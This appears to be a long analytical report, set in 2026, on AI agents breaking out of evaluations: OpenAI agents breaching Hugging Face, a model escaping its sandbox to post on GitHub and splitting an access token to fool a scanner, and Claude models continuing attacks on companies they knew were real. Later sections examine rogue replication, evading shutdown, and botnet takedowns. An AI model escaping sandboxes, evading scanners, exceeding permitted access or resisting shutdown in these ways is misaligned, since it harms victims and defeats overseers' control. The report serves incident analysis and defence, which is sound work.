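OpenAI has since changed how its staff respond to alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find concerning behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of an important security boundary, page people at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

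If each step takes its full 30 minutes, staff pause the agents after an hour. On that schedule, they would have paused the agents by 13:03 on 19 July, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

This assumes that staff would have known what to pause. The alert on 19 July was about unusual account activity, and responders connected it with ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload. These would let staff pause a whole category while they look for the source. Without such tools, time could run out while responders are still tracing the alert.

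The rule also depends on what people count as a false alert. The scanning that staff investigated on 27 June was real, so under a strict reading of the new rule they would have had to pause the test even if the scanning looked harmless. But a tired engineer might read the rule less strictly, and the alert might never have been classed as severe.

OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Its longer-term goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Stopping by default is sensible for tests because staff can run them again. But the shutdown system would need its own credentials on machines that agents can't reach, because agents on 19 July obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Even then, an hour is as long as the entire brief ten-GPU deployment that Redwood Research describes.

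OpenAI says it is also clarifying who can approve a restart. Given the premature restart on 7 July, this change may matter as much as the pause, provided that whoever approves a restart must first know what caused the incident.

There seem to be no published figures on how often staff have paused work under the new rule, how long they took or how many alerts were false. In a notice before the release of its Astra model, OpenAI listed other safeguards: stronger protection and encryption for model weights. In its safety overview for the released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added that it monitors agents' full records, including their reasoning, and that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. These measures could make a rogue deployment less likely and easier to notice, but they don't show how fast people respond to an alert.

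### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI had already paused and restored one model with more success. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, it had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the public instructions for the challenge called for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted its result publicly.

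In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access token. The model then split the token in two and rejoined it when the code ran, so the scanner did not detect the full token. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, but one miss was an attempt to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, which seems more serious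 than that.

By 20 July, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This restart went better than the one on 7 July because OpenAI had changed the model and its monitoring, rather than only a server. The task was also smaller, since few people had access and the monitor could alert a user in each session.

OpenAI had probably restored this model before the attack on Hugging Face, so it already knew that a persistent model might break out of a sandbox, and it had a monitor that could pause one. But it deliberately left such safeguards off during ExploitGym.

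The pause also couldn't undo what the model had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people in the challenge had read it. Six later record-setting entries cite the post, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the method there and built on it.

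## What the hacked organisations noticed: Hugging Face and the Claude evaluations

Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July 2026, six days before OpenAI began to stop them, without knowing whose agents they were. Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real organisations' systems that year, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic learned of those break-ins only in late July, by searching old records. By the end of the month it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

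### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise in the alerts from its security tools. The company discovered the break-in when this system connected several alerts. This is the alert grouping described earlier, with a language model judging which alerts belong together.

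Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected it "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. The agents had been running commands on the company's servers since 16:07 on Saturday, and the last action it recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, about 46 hours later. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the alert, so it is unclear how much of that time it took to detect the agents and how much to stop them.

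On 27 July Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which is less flattering about the detection. The IT company noze summarised it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts didn't get the priority they deserved, and nobody connected them while the agents were spreading. The two accounts are compatible if the AI sorting connected the warnings late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

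A weekend is a long time in an attack like this, because by OpenAI's count the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. They also did little that would disrupt the service. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agents sent destructive commands to cloud services only as simulations (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's staff had opened their investigation on 5 July because a server had stopped working, but Hugging Face had no crash to investigate.

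Most of the agents' many actions failed, and failures often leave traces. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alert, it will set off ten alerts on average, and the chance of it setting off none is about one in 22,000. But ten alerts over two days on several systems are easy to overlook. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* similarly points out that the noise from failed attempts can expose an attack but also hide the actions that matter.

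### Removing the agents

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, then began replacing others as a precaution.

Rebuilding was better than deleting suspicious programs one at a time. According to noze, the agents had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines. They had also taken a signing key from Hugging Face, which gave them the same way back in as the key that agents stole from OpenAI's package store. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention the key separately, but it may be among the credentials the company replaced.

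Responders also had to consider that the agents might be reading their messages. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside researchers published in September, describes agents searching the company's internal chat service, Slack. These agents were looking for information about their test, but agents trying to survive could have searched for the shutdown plan. A response team therefore needs a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the systems under attack.

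After the clean-up, Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code) in its repositories, according to noze. But OpenAI reports that an agent changed a private repository on 13 July and proposed merging the change, and that the branch was later deleted. A review of only what remained in the repositories would have missed the change. Neither company reports that any of the agents' code reached a released product.

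### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

The agents ran their whole attack on Hugging Face through a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, rather than connecting directly from OpenAI. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that program and then matched them to records from its own servers, according to passages quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

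Those outside logs were a lucky find, because Hugging Face's own records would have shown few of the agents' early actions. Of the 17,613 actions in the reconstruction, 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into the company's servers. A victim without the attacker's logs would know much less about how the attack began.

Much of the evidence in the logs was unreadable at first because the agents had split up, compressed and encrypted their data. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the data. If staff had replaced only the credentials that the plain search found, the other three quarters might still have worked.

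There was too much material to decode and sort by hand, so Hugging Face used AI. It first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the analysis. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model itself kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

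METR's investigators ran into similar filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the same attack, until OpenAI switched the filters off for them. A victim in the middle of an attack may not have time to arrange that. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That is sensible for a company that already has the hardware and staff, but a smaller one might do better to ask its AI provider in advance for permission to use its models to analyse attacks.

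The reconstruction still missed some of what the agents had left behind. To get code out to the internet, they had stored fragments of it in nearly a million links on a link-shortening site, each fragment leading to the next. Swarm traces followed these chains and reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads. Hugging Face told the researchers that it knew of the payloads and the use of link shorteners, but not of this list of links. The links had been public for over two months and contained Hugging Face access keys. The company had revoked the keys in July, so even the copies it hadn't found no longer worked.

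### What ended the attack

Hugging Face's count of actions suggests that the attack was already slowing when the company cut the agents off. The rates below are calculated from the company's daily totals, as reported by noze.

| Date | Actions recovered | Actions per hour | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 | Agents set up their base at a Modal customer |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | They looked for a way into Hugging Face |
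| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | They broke in and spread |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Many agents' runs ended at about 01:30 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | Hugging Face cut off access |

About 94% of the recovered actions came before 13 July, and the hourly rate halved on 12 July. METR links that drop to the sudden, publicly unexplained end of many runs and to the lack of anything useful for fooling the test's scorer. It would be odd for Hugging Face's defences to stop programs running at OpenAI all at the same time.

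Hugging Face still deserves credit for ending what remained of the intrusion. The agents' transcripts support its statement that it cut off their access on 13 July. The remaining agents had done serious damage after the others stopped. On 12 July they used stolen credentials to move around the company's internal network, and on 13 July they were still copying data and trying to keep their access.

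But the company's containment was never tested against the attack at full strength. If the runs had continued, about 700 agents might have been looking for another way in on Monday afternoon, with coordinators dividing the work among them. This case therefore doesn't show that cutting network access and replacing credentials would keep out a group of that size.

### How the two companies found that they had the same attacker

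When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind it. It could see the base at Modal's customer and the public websites the agents used to pass commands, but these belonged to other people.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials they had found in the agents' outside storage, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

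A shared credential isn't conclusive, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where anyone could have found them. Hugging Face had also come across the same outside storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store, which made the case much stronger. A stranger would have had little reason to use that server's name.

OpenAI's models kept running during the seven days between the cut-off and this discovery, and on 19 July agents took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's public notice didn't include the server name or the storage account. If investigators had found them by then and shared them with AI companies, OpenAI might have recognised its server within hours. The two companies were even in contact on 17 July about the safety of OpenAI's own data. Hugging Face may not have found the name yet, or may have held it back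 because it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Even so, victims of an AI attack should share such details early, because the company running the model may not know that it is responsible.

Until somebody identifies the company running the model, the victim can only defend its own systems. Hugging Face could close flaws, cancel credentials and block connections, and it could ask the owners of the outside services to remove what the agents had put there. But the agents could then switch to another service, as they had when blocked earlier. Their model ran on OpenAI's computers, and only OpenAI could turn it off.

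This case was also unusually easy to resolve once the two companies had shared information, because OpenAI admitted responsibility and stopped the models. Schneier thinks it would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. In that case, a victim might know exactly where the attack came from and still have to block it for months. If criminals were running a copy of the weights, there might be no company to contact.

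### Claude's break-ins, found months later

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July staff began reviewing records of 141,006 past runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. They looked for signs that it had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. They found possible cases the same day, and by the next day they had identified six runs in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations.

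All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the target's name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, its written reasoning shows that it came to recognise the systems as real, and it carried on. A monitor reading that reasoning at the time could have flagged the clear statement that the systems were real.

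In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that downloads new packages to scan them for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real.

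In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that only its newest model stopped, but cautions that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

Anthropic regards all this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. That fairly describes how the runs began, but it fits less well with the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking it. Like the runs at OpenAI, these were literally rogue deployments inside approved jobs, but Claude did not cause the lack of a network restriction and did not deliberately try to escape.

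The earliest incidents date from April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity. Claude got in by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords, and an organisation with weak passwords is probably not watching its systems closely either. Hugging Face, which used AI to sort its alerts, was much better prepared than most victims.

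PyPI's automatic security checks removed Claude's package after only about an hour, which limited how many systems could install it. But the removal didn't lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic. PyPI receives malicious packages from many sources, and this one presumably looked like any other.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the first suspicious records turned up and before it knew how many incidents there were. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had let their test continue in June. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests were already over, but the halt prevented new ones while staff worked out what had gone wrong. On 27 July the company notified Irregular and began contacting the victims. It also promised more continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on outside suppliers.

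### Live alerts and searches of old logs

Hugging Face's alerts led to action within about two days, while Anthropic took about three months to discover its incidents. Staff found them in a day once they looked, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the records in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic describes its review as proactive, but it began only after a competitor had announced a similar problem.

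Regular searches would remove most of this kind of delay. If staff search every 30 days, the next search comes 15 days after an incident on average, and 30 days at most. Searching daily cuts the average to half a day. That could be soon enough to catch a deployment designed to last for months, but responders would still need live alerts to interrupt an attack that spreads through a company in 13 hours.

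False alarms are easier to handle in a search of past runs than in live monitoring, because staff can review the results during working hours. Suppose software had searched Anthropic's 141,006 runs, found all six real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. Staff would have had 147 records to read, only 4% of them real cases. At an hour each, four people could have finished in a week. Live monitoring with the same error rate would produce as many false alarms over time, but staff would have to respond to each one within minutes.

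Unlike an alert, a search can also examine events that happened before anyone knew they were a problem, if someone kept the records. But it covers only the records that staff choose to include. Anthropic's search covered only hacking tests, so it provides no evidence about Claude's behaviour in training or in everyday work inside the company.

Searchers also need some idea of what they are looking for. Anthropic got that idea from OpenAI and searched for models that had reached the internet from sealed tests. Such a search would miss an agent that did harm without going online. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR had missed most of the relevant activity for a similar reason. The people behind Swarm traces found their evidence partly by chance. Three of them had learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June, and they came across a dozen strange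 links while investigating.

Alerts for unusual behaviour can flag anything that differs from normal, so they depend less on knowing the exact pattern in advance. But staff still have to recognise what an unusual event means, which Hugging Face was slow to do.

Anthropic hasn't explained how it searched the 141,006 records or how many cases the search might have missed. Staff could estimate the number missed by planting known examples in the logs. If they added 50 altered records and the search found 40, it would probably catch about 80% of similar cases. Six real finds would then suggest that one or two more remain undiscovered. The estimate depends on how well the planted examples represent real cases, and they can't include kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. METR reviewed Anthropic's wider claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, and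 said in October 2026 that it was not confident the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

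## Copies running outside the developer: what they need and what can cut it off

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because their models ran on its own machines. Once a copy of the weights has left a developer's systems, the developer has to rely on cloud companies, banks, network operators and the owners of hijacked machines to cut it off.

### How much hardware a copy needs

Accelerators work on weights held in their own memory, so the size of a model largely determines how many chips it needs:

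memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. One trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. An NVIDIA H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the model with 128 gigabytes left over.

Agents need that spare memory to hold what they have read and written so far. If this takes a quarter of a megabyte per word, a task with 100,000 words needs 25 gigabytes, and the server can work on five such tasks at once. Running 50 agents on one copy, as in the compute accounting example, would require shorter tasks or more chips.

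Storing the parameters less precisely makes stolen weights quicker to transfer and reduces the number of chips needed to run the model, but usually makes its output somewhat worse. The table shows the effect on the number of chips, assuming each has 141 gigabytes of memory and not counting the working memory the model needs.

| Parameters | Size at one byte each | Chips needed | Size at half a byte each | Chips needed |
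|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 5 TB | 36 | 2.5 TB | 18 |
| 1 trillion | 1 TB | 8 | 0.5 TB | 4 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 1 | 61 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 | 13.5 GB | 1 |

The top row is probably the closest to today's best models. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of these are thought to have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a copy would need five eight-chip servers. At 700 watts per chip, they would draw 28 kilowatts, which would be hard to hide in a flat.

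The bottom two rows match models that anyone can download. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a 122-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen on two 80-gigabyte chips and a 27-billion-parameter version on one. The smaller version can also run on a good gaming card.

A copy can be spread over several machines, each holding part of the model and passing its results to the next. The delay between distant machines limits its speed more than bandwidth does. If each word requires 32 kilobytes to pass between machines, a connection of one gigabyte a second can carry about 30,000 words a second. But with 20 machines in different cities and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each handover, a single agent produces one word a second and needs nearly three hours to write 10,000.

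Researchers at Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model ran slowly, but the hardware cost only about $825, or about $55 per box. A small model can run almost anywhere, but it is much less capable than a frontier model. An escaped frontier model would need equipment that few people own.

### The argument for rogue replication

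In 2024 METR described a threat it called "rogue replication". Agents outside anyone's control would earn money, spend it on hardware, run more copies there and use those copies to earn more. METR looked for a decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication and didn't find one.

The agents would first need an income, and online fraud is an obvious source because criminals already live off it. If ten agents share a copy that costs $576 a day, as in the earlier example, each must earn $57.60 a day to cover the rent. Air and colleagues put the price of the single chip that runs their smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, or at most $48 a day. A person could earn that much, so an agent that works as well as a person online probably could too.

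Agents with money could rent servers through front companies or pay people to buy chips for them. Some providers have rented out eight-chip servers without checking who the customer was, and shops sell gaming graphics cards to anyone. Agents could also break into other people's machines instead of renting or buying their own.

METR doubted that authorities could remove every copy, because the agents could spread them over many hidden sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one within a year. They would miss five on average. If finding one site doesn't help them find the others, the chance of finding all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The agents can start again from any missed site that still has the weights and some money.

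The assumption that the sites are independent is weak, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. They might all pick the same kind of provider or make the same mistake in setting up a server. Investigators who discover such a habit at one site can search for it everywhere. To avoid this, the agents would have to be good at varying their methods, which is much harder than running a server.

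### Objections to it

Cloud providers can close accounts, and payments leave records. An agent that rents a hundred servers has to deal with many companies, any of which might ask questions. More copies can do more work and are more dangerous, but they are also easier to find because they create more bills, more traffic and more victims who complain.

Large models also need scarce machines. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so many resources. Other experts in the article said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. That traffic is less likely to be noticed when the copy moves between two rented servers, because there may be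 nobody watching either end. The transfer times calculated earlier for stolen weights also apply here, and they are short on a fast connection.

Even a successful group of rogue agents would be small compared with a legitimate company. If the group acquired 1,000 accelerators, a developer with 100,000 would still have a hundred times as much computing power for finding it and fixing the weaknesses it exploits. This advantage shrinks if the developer's own models are also untrustworthy, or if nobody uses the computing power for this work.

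These objections make a convincing case that escaped copies would struggle to run at large scale, but they don't show that anyone could find every copy. Governments and cloud companies could probably keep escaped frontier models to a small number of sites, but they probably couldn't prove that none were left. How much a few surviving copies matter depends on what the model can do with little hardware, which is changing quickly.

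### What models have done in tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. RepliBench divides replication into obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing them on new hardware and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. This standard is generous, since a 7% success rate per try is enough to meet it. The institute scored each skill separately and never asked a model to do the whole sequence.

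In 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether an agent could carry out the whole sequence when given a single instruction to break into a particular server and install a working copy of the model and its software there. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model refused in 77 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47, or 19%. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 33% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which came out nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead.

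The copies could then make further copies. In one trial, the 27-billion-parameter model started on a server in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The agents would run out of machines before reaching the nearly 17 million copies that hourly doubling would produce in a day. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips. They didn't test this, because their instructions to the agents named the target.

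In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that used a language model to find its own targets and work out how to get into each one. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it installed itself on an average of 20.4. It also read public warnings about flaws discovered after the model's training and used them in 41 of 67 attempts, so organisations may have only days to install a fix.

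Only some of the infected machines had a GPU. The others were supposed to send their questions to a copy of the model on one that did. Responders could therefore disable many infected machines by disconnecting the few that run the model, provided they found all of them. But in the main experiment, a shared pool of chips handled every question, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have sped up the spread. In a separate test of the harder step, the worm set up a working model on a new GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Its growth in the main runs was roughly linear before it slowed, which is much less alarming than repeated doubling.

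In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether an AI worm could spread over cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers behind the TV-box experiment, put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face used for its investigation, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but couldn't put them together. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate.

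Such a worm would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. If it doubled every three days, responders would have to delete about 21% of the copies daily to stop the total growing, compared with half if it doubled daily. But the boxes belong to millions of people who don't monitor them. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the worm, that they had told it to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, according to Nolan. That is a fair criticism of any claim that such a worm could spread today, but the forecast depends more on how quickly small models improve.

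#### Whether anyone was defending the machines

No one tried to stop the agents in any of these three experiments. The servers in Palisade's tests each had one simple flaw and no intrusion detection. Every machine on Guan and colleagues' network had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

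The newest hacking tests address part of this objection. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them a head start. The network still had no security team watching it, and the models weren't trying to copy themselves.

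Models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking into networks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's hacking tests, gave the model 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. An agent that breaks in reliably but is noticed half the time could still do a lot of damage in a few hours, but it would have more trouble keeping a hundred secret servers running for a year.

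The part of METR's argument about money and rented hardware has been tested the least realistically. None of the 2026 experiments required an agent to earn the money to pay for its hardware, get past a provider's fraud checks or move to a new host after losing an account. A developer could test this with a cooperating cloud company, whose staff would try to find and close the agent's accounts while the agent tried to keep them open.

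All of these tests also instructed the models to replicate or attack, so they measure ability and give little evidence of whether models would do either uninstructed. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, even as success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also report that companies have relaxed their rules on replication, which is odd given how fast success rates have risen. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that no longer holds up a release, and Anthropic removed it from the capabilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards.

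### Who can cut off a copy

Several organisations can each cut off something a copy needs, but none of them can do it everywhere. Nobody seems to have published response times for cutting off a self-replicating AI, so the times below come from attacks and exercises that each resemble part of the problem.

| What the copy loses | Who controls it | How fast it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | No published time; the software site PyPI removed Claude's malicious package in about an hour |
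| Payment | Banks, card companies and currency exchanges | No published time |
| Network connection | The site's network provider or its own staff | Bath's manager approved a block on outgoing traffic in three minutes, nine days into the attack |
| Stolen machine | Its owner | 2 to 20 minutes at one organisation, never at another |
| Credential | Whoever issued it | OpenAI took over seven hours to delete an administrator account its agents had made |

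A cloud provider has the most direct control, since it can stop a machine and delete its disks without the customer's help, but it has difficulty knowing which machine to stop. A rogue copy that answers its own agents' requests looks like any other customer's language model, and the provider usually has no right to read what customers' programs are doing. If agents are using a stolen account, closing it also cuts off the real customer, so staff may want to phone the customer first. Meanwhile, the agents can prepare a replacement elsewhere.

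Freezing payments takes longer to work, because a copy that costs $576 a day can keep running for ten days on $5,760 paid in advance. Agents might also hold cryptocurrency in a wallet that no bank controls, though to buy hardware they would need an exchange or a supplier that accepts it. Payment records may be more useful than the freeze. If one account paid for servers at four companies, investigators who find the first server can use the records to find the other three.

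Cutting a copy's network connection contains it but leaves it running. The network provider has to know the right address to block, and agents can hide theirs by passing traffic through other people's machines. Blocking the address that a victim sees might disconnect only an innocent person's router.

Some owners of hijacked machines have cut them off within minutes, while others have not responded at all. In an exercise it reported in August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent teams of friendly hackers into two organisations at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation took infected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The hackers there read the security team's email to check whether anyone had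 noticed them.

In a CISA test of two critical infrastructure organisations, the faster security team quickly isolated the initial intrusion, but CISA's red team still took over the main Windows network at both, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). An AI worm would also spread to machines whose owners differ in how well they detect and respond to intrusions. If even a tenth of them never look at their alerts, the worm can keep running on their machines while everyone else removes it.

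Revoking credentials can keep a copy that has its own weights from getting into new machines, but it doesn't stop the copy from running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about AI worms: a worm that has spread widely may survive the loss of its first server, but dividing up networks, isolating machines, revoking credentials and fixing security flaws still cut off its routes to new machines.

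Hardware that the agents have bought is the hardest to take away, because no provider can shut it off. Somebody has to find the building, and police need permission to enter it, possibly in a country that doesn't want to help. The electricity supplier could cut the power, but a single server running a compressed model doesn't use enough to stand out among ordinary businesses.

If one cloud company closes the copies' accounts on Monday and another waits until Wednesday, the copies have two days to move. The companies would do better to share what they know privately, identify as many sites as possible, and then act together. The drawback is that the copies can spread while investigators prepare, which is also the risk when a single company watches an intruder before removing it. People who remove other kinds of malicious software from thousands of machines have long had to choose between acting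 immediately and waiting to act together.

### Why nobody can recall leaked weights

Weights are a file, and copying them leaves the original in place. Running the file doesn't require the developer's permission, and a person can keep it on a disconnected drive for years. The developer can ask websites to take it down and can sue people who share it, but neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can't count those copies, so it could never confirm that the last one was gone.

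Investigators can find exact copies of a model by searching for its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different fingerprint, so the search will miss a copy that has been compressed or trained a little further.

Developers who publish a model's weights accept in advance that copies will run outside their control. Someone who runs a published model without safeguards may not be breaking any rule its developer set. In that case the copy isn't strictly a rogue deployment, but it is just as hard to shut down. Public weights also make it easier for an agent to copy itself. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face to the new machine instead of copying 119 gigabytes from the old one. Hugging Face could prevent such downloads by removing the model from its site, but this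 wouldn't affect copies already running.

A shortage of hardware only delays someone who steals a frontier model. The thief may need five servers to run it today, but compression and cheaper chips will lower that number, and the stolen file will still work. In the meantime, the developer can make the stolen copy less dangerous by repairing the flaws the model can exploit, replacing any credentials it may have had access to, and giving defenders access to newer models.

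## Botnet takedowns: the record of removing software from many machines

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled by a hidden operator. Each computer runs a program, called a bot, usually without the owner's knowledge. The operator can use the bots to steal passwords, send spam or install more malicious software. Botnet takedowns are the closest precedent for removing a rogue AI from many machines, because defenders are removing unwanted software from computers they don't own, often in dozens of countries at once.

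To take down a botnet, defenders have to cut the bots off from their operator, usually by seizing or blocking the command servers that send out orders, and also clean the infected machines. They have been much better at cutting bots off than at cleaning machines.

### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that infected computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw on 23 October 2008, and the worm appeared on 21 November. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. A year after the worm appeared, its early versions were on between five and thirteen million computers.

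Every day, each machine infected with Conficker calculated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions, so there was no fixed command server for police to seize. Defenders had to block every address on the list, because the operator needed to register only one. Researchers worked out the calculation, which let them produce each day's list in advance.

Microsoft, security researchers and the registries (the companies that manage address endings such as .com) formed a group to register the addresses first. They pointed many of them at their own servers, called sinkholes, which recorded the infected machines that made contact. The group announced itself on 12 February 2009, 83 days after the worm appeared, and by then it held every address the worm would use over the next ten days. It had no court order, and the registries cooperated voluntarily. ICANN, which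 coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees. The Chinese authorities also agreed quickly, which the group hadn't expected.

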